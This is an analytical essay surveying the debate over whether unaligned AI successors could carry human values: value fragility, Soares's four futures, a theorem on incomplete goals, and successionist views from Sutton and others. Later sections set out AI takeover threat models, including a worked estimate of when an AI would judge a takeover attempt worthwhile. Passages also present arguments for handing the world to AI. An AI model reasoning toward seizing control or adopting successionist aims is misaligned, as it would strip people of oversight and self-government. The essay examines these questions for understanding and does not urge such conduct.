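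Barnett expects AIs to have preferences built from human concepts of what is valuable, because developers train them largely on human writing. Those preferences may still differ from ours, but he rejects the usual picture of a machine with random goals. He admits that an AI could learn our concepts without caring about any of them. Researchers can measure how close the values of existing systems are to ours.

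Barnett argues that few people are total utilitarians. Most who create more conscious creatures do so for reasons other than increasing total happiness, such as food. Most people want to preserve wild habitats, which a utilitarian might prefer to cover with data centres full of happy minds. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on comfort for themselves and their families. Whether the AIs doing the work were conscious would depend on what was cheapest, as it would in a civilisation run by AIs. He concludes that from a total utilitarian perspective the value of alignment is very uncertain and may be close to neutral.

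### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, thought Barnett had missed the main source of value. He argued that, for a total utilitarian, nearly all the value would come from people deliberately trying to create it, and hardly any from side effects of the economy. Someone who designs minds for their own sake can choose exactly what those minds experience, whereas someone who needs workers will choose whatever does the job, and any happiness is incidental. Christiano had made nearly the same point in a comment. If an AI's goal is to make some kind of object and the objects happen to have good experiences, he wrote, the result will probably contain little value, because nobody is optimising for it.

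Greenblatt asks who would spend resources on good lives, and how well. He expects people to become much wiser over time, or at least to have much wiser advisers, and he thinks thoughtful people would then agree with one another more than they would with AIs. Some of the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they describe as altruism, and he guesses the fraction will grow. A minority could also be enough. Suppose 10% of people, weighted by wealth, want to create vast numbers of good lives, while the other 90% compete for status. The 90% may bid for land on Earth or the most beautiful stars, so the 10% could buy most of the computing power cheaply.

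AIs might also try to create good experiences, but Greenblatt thinks the experiences they consider good could easily be worth a hundred times less to him for the same amount of computing. People and AIs may both be largely selfish, but that would lower the value of both futures without favouring either.

Barnett replied that he had worded part of the essay badly and didn't mean that most value would come from AIs at work. But he saw no reason to dismiss consumption. If an AI selfishly gives itself an extremely intense good experience, he argued, a utilitarian should count that experience as fully as one created out of kindness. He also asked why humans should be more inclined than AIs to reflect and be generous. He thought faith in human reflection rested more on wishful thinking than on studies of how people behave. Since aligned AI might make a small human population enormously rich, a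 utilitarian might prefer a much larger population of AIs who each consumed less.

How the two futures compare depends heavily on the value of ordinary consumption. Suppose a human civilisation and an AI civilisation each devote 10% of their resources to creating good lives and consume the rest. The humans' altruistic projects are worth 1 per unit of resources, and the AIs' are worth 0.01, using Greenblatt's factor of a hundred. If consumption is worth only 0.01 per unit in both, the human future is worth about 0.11 per unit and the AI future about 0.01, making the human future about eleven times better. If consumption is worth 0.5, the figures are about 0.55 and 0.45, which is close to Barnett's rough parity.

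Greenblatt has the stronger argument here, though not by as much as he thinks. Barnett is right that a selfish being can optimise its own pleasure as deliberately as an altruist optimises someone else's. But there are only about ten billion people, and if they don't want to multiply, they can have only so much experience. The same is true of a few selfish AIs. Consumption can therefore produce a lot of value only if there are a great many consumers, and Greenblatt doubts that AIs will want experiences for themselves, since current training seems more likely to make them care about outcomes in the world. His forecast that people will become wiser and more generous is much less well supported, because it relies on a trend in philanthropy and a hope about how reflection will turn out.

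### Known values against a fresh draw

Shah's argument doesn't depend on humans being especially good. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values that use human moral concepts, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. An AI aligned with humanity as a whole would give your values a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI would draw its values at random from the million, so the expected weight on yours would be one in a million. Even if your values get little weight from the aligned AI, they get a thousand times more than they could expect from the unaligned one.

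Barnett answered that every new generation also forms its values anew. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 or 1,000 years ago, he argued, so utilitarian values can't be a fixed part of human nature, and someone who fears unaligned AI should fear their great-grandchildren almost as much. Shah said he was somewhat worried about future humans, but that he has far more in common with them than with an AI.

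Barnett also thought the toy model made good values too rare, because wanting to create many good experiences is a simple idea that any conscious being might arrive at. Shah replied that simplicity can't fully explain why some humans are utilitarians, since they also feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and an AI may have none of these.

Late in the exchange, they turned out to have been imagining different kinds of AI. Shah asked Barnett to define "unaligned AI", and said he might well agree with Barnett's position but would take it to mean something like "we were pretty successful with alignment". Barnett replied that he meant the AI that companies would build if every alignment researcher quit tomorrow. Engineers would still train it to be docile and helpful, and it would differ from its users roughly as an employee differs from an employer. Barnett's parity claim is much more plausible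 for this kind of AI than for the ruthless optimiser that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

By the end, Barnett and Shah also disagreed less about the main thesis than the length of their argument suggests. Barnett put the chance that alignment work does harm by total utilitarian standards above 30%, and perhaps above 40%. Shah had already said that alignment work was plausibly harmful by those standards. He objected to Barnett using such an uncertain conclusion to argue against slowing AI down.

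Both sides mostly discuss how much good a successor would do, but it might also do harm. One of Christiano's commenters, who gives special weight to suffering, pointed out that pain evolved because it usefully guides behaviour. An AI indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of worker minds that felt pain, because this was efficient. A reader of Barnett's essay thought that pain would be too crude a motivator for clever minds, but that fear and stress might still be useful. In the model, even a slightly negative overlap can outweigh a small human share. So a utilitarian who accepts that AIs at work may be conscious has to ask how they are treated as well as how many there are.

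### People now alive, and humanity in particular

Barnett's conclusion changes if it matters who benefits. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has a strong reason to want aligned AI, because an AI that shares human preferences will try to keep those people alive and make them better off. But they also have a reason to hurry, because advanced AI might make people far richer and extend their lives, and many people now alive would die during a long delay. Barnett estimates that delay would harm people now alive if the risk of extinction or something similarly bad were below about one in three.

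Other people want humanity itself to continue, over and above the interests of any particular humans. They should favour alignment in almost any scenario, and delay whenever the risk to the species is more than negligible. Barnett points out that this view could justify postponing a cure for ageing by a century to reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die as a result. He rejects the view as a prejudice in favour of one species. He thinks human extinction would be terrible mainly because everyone alive would die, and that it would not be far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades.

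This list leaves out the position that Greenblatt and Shah hold. They want the future to go well by the values they would endorse on reflection. They are neither loyal to the species as such nor simple total utilitarians. Someone with this view could welcome a non-human successor, but wouldn't consider all preferences equally good to satisfy. Barnett's parity result is strongest for someone who cares how much preferences are satisfied and hardly at all what those preferences are for.

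### Advocates of succession

Christiano regards a handover to unaligned AI as a fallback, but some prominent people now say we should welcome succession. Sigal Samuel of Vox defines "AI successionists" as people who think AI is our rightful heir and that it would be wrong to hold it back or align it with human values, even if humans go extinct as a result. Few of the people usually associated with the idea hold all of these views.

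Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, comes fairly close to this view. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because nobody governs humanity as a whole or can impose a common plan, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that either AIs or humans augmented by AI will take over, and he encouraged people to be proud of it. In his account, the universe has passed from dust to stars, planets and then life, and is now entering an age in which intelligent beings are designed.

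The four steps concern only who will hold power, so they would be just as sound if the successors filled the galaxy with misery. Sutton accepted that some possible outcomes are bad. He said we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship doesn't settle the matter, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to a generation of Nazis. He would rather give AIs sound values without planning their lives, as good parents do with their children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, and thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop as one person wants. But he also suggested that change should be voluntary.

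That condition covers only how the change happens and leaves open what the successors will want. It also fits badly with the rest of his argument, because people's consent won't make much difference if the most intelligent beings gain power whatever anyone thinks. *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) reports on a lecture Sutton gave in Singapore a few months earlier, where he was more confident and predicted that superintelligent AI would be an "unalloyed good". He also warned that calls for safety are often calls for centralised control, and said we should change the world AIs live in, so that cooperating makes sense to them, instead of changing the AIs.

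Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity, requires that the successor be worthy. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises Faggella's view as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Faggella's guests define "worthy" differently. The cosmologist Martin Rees told him, in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, that consciousness is what matters. By Christiano's distinction this is the wrong test, because consciousness would make an AI a moral patient but not necessarily a good successor, since cruel or trivial-minded beings can also be conscious.

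Shapiro used to believe in succession and still takes the argument seriously. He grants that nothing in physics requires humans to remain superior to machines, although he no longer thinks we should let them replace us. His concession is about R, the resources a civilisation commands, and doesn't show whether more capable beings would do anything worthwhile.

In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Read literally, the post makes intelligence the only condition for success, but one sentence on social media is weak evidence of anyone's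 considered view.

A week or so earlier, Torres had argued in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the label hides a more common position. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley expect posthumans to take over but reject AI successors, and want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2017 that humans could be a bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or could work out how to merge with machines. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, in The Nation, objects that people uploaded into computers would be so different from us that they would count as a new species. Altman has since said that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, not entities to replace them.

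Torres regards both positions as favouring human extinction, and they are equally bad for someone who wants the biological species to survive. But they are very different for someone who cares about values, because an uploaded person might keep most of their loves and loyalties, as Hanson's ems do, while an AI heir might have none of them.

Forethought, a research organisation, has published a defence of handing over to AIs that pursue the good. This is the most demanding condition anyone in this group proposes. Forethought's main worry is that the result might seem alien to us. It answers that the future will probably be far from ideal anyway and that human values will change enormously over long periods whatever we do, so the handover only has to be better than a poor alternative. It also suggests letting present-day values govern the space around us while distant regions are used to produce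 as much value as possible. It adds that on many philosophical views, what is objectively good is what we would want if we reflected ideally, so a result that seems alien now might not seem so after such reflection. These replies are reasonable if the AIs do pursue the good, but they don't help anyone check that, and a mistaken handover would be as permanent as any other.

Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even optimistic visions of rule by a superintelligence leave little room for people to determine their own future. She describes a researcher at a leading AI company who saw no alternative to such rule becoming permanent and consoled himself that this was better than everyone dying. Her objection might apply even to a perfectly benevolent AI, because someone who values self-government for its own sake loses it in the handover, however closely the new ruler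 shares their other values.

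## The view that slightly wrong values lose almost everything

Christiano and Barnett think successors with values of their own might still do a great deal of good, but Yudkowsky thinks they almost certainly wouldn't. He argues in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit, in detail, both human morality and what he calls metamorals. Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to criticise and improve their moral views.

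Yudkowsky would welcome a future very different from the present, such as a galaxy full of strange beings who traded goods we couldn't imagine and lived lives we couldn't follow. But he thinks we would get such a galaxy only if human values shaped the future. Otherwise he would expect something dull and pointless, and his usual example is a universe filled with paperclips. He says people who call this attitude provincial are relying on human values themselves, because the wish for a varied universe full of different minds exists in some human brains and would be absent from a machine whose goal was to make paperclips.

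The essay combines two ideas. The first is that good things come about because somebody who values them works to produce them. If everyone stops holding the relevant values, nothing steers the universe towards a worthwhile state or brings the values back. Greenblatt used a similar idea against Barnett when he argued that the side effects of an economy would be worth little. The second idea is that human value has many parts, and losing a single part can ruin the whole.

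### One missing value

To illustrate the second idea, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all of human morality but no sense of boredom. It works out the best experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. A second mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third values everything except experience, so it makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one omission would do this much damage, but not that every omission would.

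Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being wouldn't necessarily get bored, because boredom solves a practical problem that can be solved in other ways. An agent that doesn't know which option is best should try several, then stay with the best one it has found once it has learned enough. Most possible agents would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat the best option forever. Evolution, which can't plan, turned novelty from a useful means into something people want for its own sake.

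He may well be right that boredom isn't universal, but it is less clear that a future without it would be nearly worthless. Someone who thinks only pleasant experience matters might consider an endlessly repeated moment of bliss close to ideal. Carlsmith has friends who are content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with blissful lives inside a simulation, and he notes that they would be destroyers of all value by the essay's standard.

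All three examples also remove a value completely, which is a larger change than "slightly wrong" suggests. AI risk researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that these are very particular ways of being slightly different. Elsewhere Yudkowsky claims more generally that if someone had an exact thousand-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, the value of a future built on it would fall rapidly as they altered the definition. This claim would cover small errors as well as omissions, but it needs a separate argument.

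### Soares's four futures

Soares compared four possible futures in a 2022 essay. In one, humans have a superintelligent AI that aims at what they would ideally want. In another, humans somehow never build advanced AI and never greatly increase their own intelligence. In the third, a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem controls the part of the universe we could reach. In the fourth, an AI that humans built and failed to align controls it.

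He sorted the possible outcomes into seven bins. The last column below gives his rough odds for each, converted to percentages, if humans go without superintelligence and no aliens or alien AI ever overpower them.

| Outcome | Meaning | Unaided humans, if left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Below 95%, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations | 68% |
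| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious "meh" | No worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
| Unconscious "meh" | No worse than an empty universe, with little or no experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | about 0% |

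Soares describes his numbers as unstable and off the cuff. He gives humanity without superintelligence about an 82% chance of reaching at least a weak utopia if nobody interferes. But he also gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower it, and a 30% chance that a misaligned alien AI would. That leaves a 20% chance of no interference, so humans would have only about a 16% chance of reaching a weak utopia or better by themselves.

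He is much less sure about the aliens. His best guess is that an alien civilisation would be far better than an empty universe, and that sentient sadists are fairly rare. He thinks aliens are more likely to be "brethren", who care about strange things in a way we would rightly celebrate, than the equivalent of paperclip makers. He suspects that many of the brethren would have no experiences, but thinks humans might still prefer their company to an empty universe. He expects a misaligned AI, in contrast, to produce a wasteland of tiny, meaningless molecular structures. He is about 90% confident that if we produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious.

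Soares traces the difference between aliens and AIs to how their minds arise. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and it often works on creatures that live in groups. In humans it produced affection and sympathy as rough ways of getting a social animal to reproduce. Soares thinks a similar process elsewhere would quite often produce something we could recognise. AI developers select for performance on tasks that they hope require intelligence, and he sees much less reason for that to produce anything like kindness. He also doubts that developers could fix this by rearing AIs in a pen and rewarding those that multiplied, because so many other details of their history would still differ from ours.

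Soares thinks most differences in values would lose much of the future's value, but not that every difference would lose almost all of it. His vague intuition is that value drops by a large factor at each step from humans with aligned superintelligence to unaided humans, then to aliens, then to misaligned AI. He would be glad to meet aliens even though it would leave humanity with less of the universe. But if our part were three times as large as theirs, he wouldn't give them a third of our stars to make the two equal.

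A large proportional loss can still leave a large amount. In the model, an overlap of 1% is enough for a thousandfold civilisation to beat the modest one on linear values, so Soares's aliens could waste almost everything and still outdo the present world. His case against misaligned AI is different because he puts the overlap, q, so close to zero that no plausible growth would make up for it.

Partial overlap with our values can also do harm. Soares notes that aliens who share some of our concerns are more likely to push them to extremes, good or bad, so the worst outcomes, like the best, would probably come from conscious aliens. An AI that cared about nothing we recognise would have no reason to cause suffering for its own sake.

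### Would evolved minds keep something?

This view of aliens is hard to reconcile with the wording of *Value is Fragile*. Aliens inherit nothing from human morality, so if the essay is taken literally, their future should contain almost nothing of worth. One commenter in a forum discussion of the essay argued that this is wrong, because natural selection will tend to reinvent creatures that feel pleasure and pain, and the ideals of such creatures wouldn't be random. He cares about an octopus less than a person but more than a paperclip. Anyone who disagrees, he argued, has to say how quickly value falls as we go back through our own ancestry, and whether chimpanzees matter or *Homo erectus* did. He added that if some evolved animals are worth more than paperclips, some kinds of AI might be too.

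Another participant separated two issues that the octopus example conflates: whether we value an octopus's welfare and whether it shares some of our values. Christiano similarly distinguishes moral patients from good successors.

A third participant said an octopus civilisation would be worth nothing to him, even if it had art, music and science. His opponent tested this with a series of human futures, in which humanity stays as it is, changes gradually, moves into computers, or eventually returns to bodies with new organs and a genetic material other than DNA. If we still care about the beings at the end of the series, biology can't be what matters, and it is hard to exclude octopuses with the same way of life. The third participant replied that he judged a future by how closely it resembled what he valued now and by whether he would enjoy living there. He already placed less value on the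 future in which people move into computers.

I think — no.

That is in effect the sceptic's answer when someone asks whether octopuses could carry on what he cares about, and nothing in the example forces him to change it. But the answer depends on his values. For someone who cares about welfare, or about art whoever makes it, the objection succeeds against the claim that only human inheritance produces anything of worth. It doesn't establish how much an octopus civilisation would achieve compared with a human one, and Soares expects most of the loss to come from that difference.

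### Why strong optimisation drops what the target omits

An example with two goods shows the mechanism behind fragility. Suppose a civilisation has one unit of resources to divide between a and b, which might stand for pleasure and variety. We care equally about both, with diminishing returns to each, so the true value is √a + √b. The best division is half each, which scores about 1.41. An optimiser that values only a puts everything into a and scores 1, or 71% of the best. It has no aversion to b, but giving any resources to b would leave less for a.

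If the two goods are instead valuable only together, so that the true value is √a × √b, the best division is still half each, but the same optimiser scores zero. Yudkowsky's boredom example has this form, since he thinks bliss without variety is worth almost nothing.

An optimiser might also give b too little weight. In the next table, it maximises √a + w√b, where w is its weight on b and the correct weight is 1.

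| Weight w on b | Budget spent on b | Score if true value is √a + √b | Score if true value is √a × √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 95% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 77% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 71% | 2% |
| 0 | 0% | 71% | 0% |

Halving the weight on b loses at most a fifth of the value, even when each good is worthless without the other. A weight of a tenth preserves 20% of the value, which would otherwise be lost entirely. In this example, value is fairly robust to an optimiser getting the proportions wrong, but fragile if it leaves something out.

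That robustness requires the optimiser's values to have diminishing returns too. If it maximises a + 0.9b instead, a unit of resources always adds slightly more value when used for a than for b, so it puts everything into a. A 10% error in the weights then has the same effect as leaving b out. Whether slightly wrong values are ruinous therefore depends on the shape of both sets of values as well as the distance between them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value of a whole future behaves much like a product of many factors, which would make the harsher column the more relevant one.

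Growth can make up for some of these losses. If the goods are worth something only together, an optimiser with a budget of 1,000 that gives b a tenth of its proper weight produces about 200 times the value that a perfectly faithful civilisation gets from a budget of 1. An optimiser that ignores b entirely produces no value at any budget. So greater capacity can compensate for a good deal of distortion in values, as Hanson hopes, but not if the successors drop something essential.

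The general argument for fragility is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Carlsmith describes a variant called extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values may agree about most ordinary choices, but an extreme optimiser searches a much larger space of possibilities, where that agreement can disappear. If it disappears completely, we can't infer how good a world is by the right values from the fact that it is the best possible by the wrong ones. We should then expect a boring world, about as good as a random arrangement of matter.

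Carlsmith illustrates this with the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share their first several stops and then run to opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of robbing the poor. But if they took their theories to the limit, they would build very different worlds.

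But the agreement between two sets of values can weaken without disappearing. The optimiser that ignores b still produces a great deal of a, and when a and b are each valuable on their own, it keeps most of the value. Carlsmith says that anyone who makes the general argument needs to explain more fully when and why the two sets of values diverge.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out exact conditions under which an incomplete goal becomes ruinous. They describe the world by a set of attributes, all of which a person cares about. More of any attribute is better, but resources limit which combinations are possible. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues that goal as far as it can.

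Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the goal omits ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal includes. That would achieve more of its goal, so the state wouldn't be final.

This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the lowest level might be tolerable. The main theorem adds two conditions. The first is that, for any chosen standard, the set of possible worlds at least that good is compact, which here means that it doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, the robot eventually drives the person's utility down to any given level,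 however well it behaves along the way and whichever attributes the goal includes. The first condition is also necessary, because without it there can be an incomplete goal that the robot could pursue to the limit while repeatedly returning to acceptable states.

A small example shows how both conditions work. Suppose a and b can add up to at most 1, the true value is √a + b, and b can fall below zero without limit, as the state of an environment might if damage could always get worse. The true value is highest, at 1.25, when a is 0.25 and b is 0.75. A robot that maximises only a keeps reducing b to increase a. When a reaches 100, b is −99 and the true value is −89. The loss has no limit because each extra unit of a adds less value than the one before, while the matching reduction in b always removes one full unit of value.

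If the true value were a + b instead, the person would lose nothing, because every unit of b the robot destroyed would yield an equally good unit of a. The compactness condition fails in this example because the set of acceptable worlds is unbounded. If b couldn't fall below zero, the loss would be limited, as it is for the optimiser that keeps 71%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers tell the system to pursue revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started, and the same happens for any other pair of attributes. If none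 of the four can go below zero, the final state is still worth about 14 out of a possible 20, which is a serious loss but far from a total one.

The theorem also depends heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that the goal gives no weight to some of the things that matter, so the theorem doesn't cover an AI that values everything we do in slightly wrong proportions. The second is that nobody corrects the goal while the robot pursues it. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax the second assumption, the results are much better. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, all its improvements are real, but it would be very hard to build a robot that left a long and unknown list of things alone.

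Alternatively, the person can keep revising the goal. This doesn't help if the robot may waste resources, because it might destroy a vast amount of something valuable for a trivial gain, and the safest course is to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can tell it to pursue whatever matters most at the margin and update the instruction as conditions change. Each step then improves the world, as long as the robot moves slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't interfere with the updates. Combining both methods leads to the best possible state.

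These remedies suit a system that people still supervise. They are much less useful for predicting what an unaligned successor would do once it had control, since nobody could then revise its goals. The theorem therefore supports Yudkowsky in the specific case where a powerful successor is indifferent to something essential and nobody can correct it, but it does not establish how likely that case is.

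A later result is closer to Yudkowsky's claim about slight errors. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers AIs that learn their goals from human judgments. People often praise a situation for what it leads to, and a learning system can mistake this for approval of the situation itself. For example, most people want money mainly for what it buys, but a system could learn to value money for its own sake. The paper proves that in one constructed case, an AI that follows the learned goal brings about a severely bad outcome, and that even a slight confusion can be enough. The proof doesn't show how often such errors would be ruinous. Treating a means as an end can also produce something we value. On Yudkowsky's account, evolution did this with human boredom, and most of us are glad of it.

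### Three claims that are easy to confuse

In a set of notes on fragility, Carlsmith separates several claims that people often treat as one. *Fragility* itself is the claim that if two agents' settled values differ slightly, a future optimised very hard for one agent will be worth little to the other. Another claim is that small psychological differences between two agents lead them to different values on reflection. A third is that real agents will optimise as hard as the argument assumes.

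Any of these can be true without the others. A wide range of people might converge on the same values after enough thought, in which case fragility could be true but rarely cause trouble between them. Or they might end up with different values and still like one another's ideal worlds. Carlsmith doubts that small differences usually grow on reflection. He expects many slight variations of one person to reach the same conclusions, and he wouldn't be surprised to find the ideal futures of various other people pretty great.

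This fragility has exceptions. Someone who wants at least one paperclip would be perfectly happy in a universe run by someone who wants as many as possible, though the reverse isn't true. People who mainly want to prevent suffering should be fairly content with a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks, because none of these can suffer. An agent can also give some weight to what others want. Carlsmith thinks a modest amount of such niceness could help them a lot, especially if the agent's other desires are easy to satisfy.

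The comparison with reflection also matters for how we measure a small difference. A reviewer of an argument by Grace proposed asking under which measure of distance human values are fragile. Deleting one line from a written definition of happiness barely changes the text but may greatly change what the definition recommends. Small changes to the way an AI learns human values could have different effects from small changes to the finished goal of a machine that maximises it. Until someone specifies the measure, it is unclear which values count as "slightly wrong".

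### Paperclips as the standard example

Carlsmith also worries that the paperclip example makes fragility look more obvious than it is. A paperclip maximiser's values differ from ours far more than slightly. Even a fairly relaxed pursuit of paperclips would produce little that people value, just as a human civilisation uninterested in extreme optimisation would produce few paperclips. A fairer test would be an AI that tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but had a slightly odd idea of what those words meant. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimise before its behaviour differed radically from what we wanted.

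The paperclip maximiser also has several features that another AI might lack. It always wants more resources, and it cares about the distant future as much as the present. Its only goal is to make the same object over and over, which is boring as well as alien. A different AI might get 99% of what it wanted from a small amount of resources, or care about many things in complicated ways. But complexity alone wouldn't help us, because an AI that made an endless variety of meaningless patterns would be no better than one that made paperclips.

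A powerful agent also may not have to optimise as hard as it can. Some researchers study milder methods, such as choosing at random among the better options rather than always taking the best. A mild optimiser with a flawed goal is less likely to find the strange extremes where the flaw matters most. But Carlsmith notes that a less optimised world is worse by the agent's own standards. The agent would need some reason to hold back, such as doubt about its own values or respect for other people's.

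Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* summarises the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares as arguing that training gives AIs a tangle of strange drives, that the world best satisfying those drives is basically worthless to us, and that a superintelligent AI could take over and build that world. For the sake of argument, Carlsmith accepts that if an AI's long-term goals give no real weight to exactly the right values, pursuing those goals extremely hard leads to a roughly worthless world.

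But Carlsmith denies that we need AIs of this kind. We could aim for AIs that follow instructions safely and refuse to seize power, which he thinks leaves much more room for error. An image classifier can recognise cats reliably without seeing them as people do, though odd images that would never fool a person may still fool it. Similarly, an AI might have a concept slightly different from honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". Safety depends on whether acting on schmonesty rather than honesty would change the AI's behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He thinks the book moves too quickly from strange behaviour in some conceivable situation to catastrophe in a real one.

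Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, still thinks relying on superhuman AIs with alien drives is extremely dangerous. His argument also concerns whether such an AI would take control. If one did, and pursued its long-term goals as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, its schmonesty would give us little reason to like the result.

The fragility of value may also affect the chance of a takeover, because if we would find an AI's ideal world worthless, the AI may find ours worthless too. Suppose it values successful control of the world at 1 and a failed attempt at 0. If it values a future run by humans at 0.01, a 2% chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. If it values that future at 0.99, it should try only when its chance of success is above 99%. An AI that could get most of what it wanted in a human world would therefore be much safer,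 although Carlsmith points out that if a takeover were extremely easy, the last 1% might still make it worthwhile.

### Many powers, none of which holds your values

Many people find fragility less worrying if power remains divided among many agents. Carlsmith asks whether this helps someone whose exact values none of those agents share. If several AIs divided the universe, and one made paperclips, another staples and another thumbtacks, the result would be more varied than a universe of paperclips but hardly more valuable. In the model, if every AI has an overlap of zero, the average is also zero. The AIs might also agree to merge their goals and act as a single agent with a mixture of purposes, which would bring back the original problem.

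Carlsmith looks for reasons to be more hopeful and doesn't find a convincing one. With more agents, one is more likely to have your values, but the question was what happens if none of them does. Rivals might stop each agent from reaching the extremes where its values do most damage, but he can't think of a good concrete example, because each agent would still try to get as much as its rivals allowed. He also takes seriously the idea that agents who constantly deal with one another create something healthier than a set of private empires, but says that somebody needs to explain how.

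The two-good example offers one possible explanation. Suppose one power cares only about a, another cares only about b, and each controls half the budget. If the goods matter only in combination, either power alone would produce a worthless world, but together they produce equal amounts of both, which is the best possible result. Division helps because the two powers care about different parts of what the judge wants. It wouldn't help if they wanted things the judge doesn't value, or if the goods had to occur in the same life. For example, if one galaxy held joyless scientists and another held happy people who never discovered anything, nobody would enjoy making a discovery.

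A commenter on Carlsmith's discussion objected that if adding powerful agents with different values were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too, since each new person reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet hardly anyone thinks their own life would go better with 800 million people on Earth instead of 8 billion. The commenter saw no reason why adding AIs should be different, unless they were warlike, poorly integrated into society or inclined to unite against humans.

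This is a good reason not to assume that every powerful stranger makes us worse off. A larger population provides more trade, ideas and company. But these benefits go to people who live in the society and have something to offer it. Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky that if agents indifferent to us held practically all power, we should expect them to treat us badly.

### Fragility between people

The general argument isn't specific to AIs, and Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't also apply between humans. His clearest example is two kinds of utilitarian. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They may have the same friends, read the same blogs and agree about most practical questions. But if each could remake the universe, the classical utilitarian would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarian might leave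 it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree slightly about which experience is best, and each might then consider the other's universe a waste.

Self-interest causes a more familiar problem. If Bob wants good things for Bob, and Sally wants good things for Sally, their values conflict no matter how similar their characters are.

Yudkowsky argues that AIs will go wrong because the world corrects a mind's false beliefs, when its predictions fail, but doesn't correct its goals in the same way. An AI that thinks about what it wants and removes the contradictions could therefore end up with almost any goals. Carlsmith replies that humans also try to make their conflicting impulses consistent, and that the world doesn't correct their goals either. People start closer to one another than to an AI, but the argument doesn't establish how close they must start to end up with similar goals.

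One commenter who defended Soares's essay expected people's ideal values to converge. He predicted that working out what he would ideally want would give the same result as starting from everyone's brains, because his selfish desires would need very few resources and he would want everybody else's wishes to count. This is plausible for someone with generous and pluralistic values, though less so for a religious zealot or a committed egoist. If it holds, differences in values between such generous people would do fairly little harm. Carlsmith calls the general hope of convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended.

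Taken far enough, the argument implies that each of us should distrust everyone else, and even our own future selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change our values a little. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would make far better use of the universe than a paperclip maximiser. He suspects that part of the problem is imagining any single agent with total control.

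People have never had identical values, and they have lived together partly because nobody was powerful enough to remake the world alone. Carlsmith therefore considers the balance of power as well as the values of whoever comes next. He adds that a balance is not enough by itself, because those who care about good things need enough power to protect them.

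## The view that a small share of resources is enough

How much power people need to protect what they value depends on what they would do with it. In Forethought's *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described someone who expects almost none of the future to follow their values but still expects it to be great. This person only needs a small part of the universe to be as they want it, and the rest to contain nothing they find repugnant. In the model's terms, a tiny share s satisfies them, provided that the overlap q isn't badly negative. Someone else might be confident because what they want takes few resources for others to provide. Moorhouse thinks both outlooks are harder to defend than they first appear, though not hopeless.

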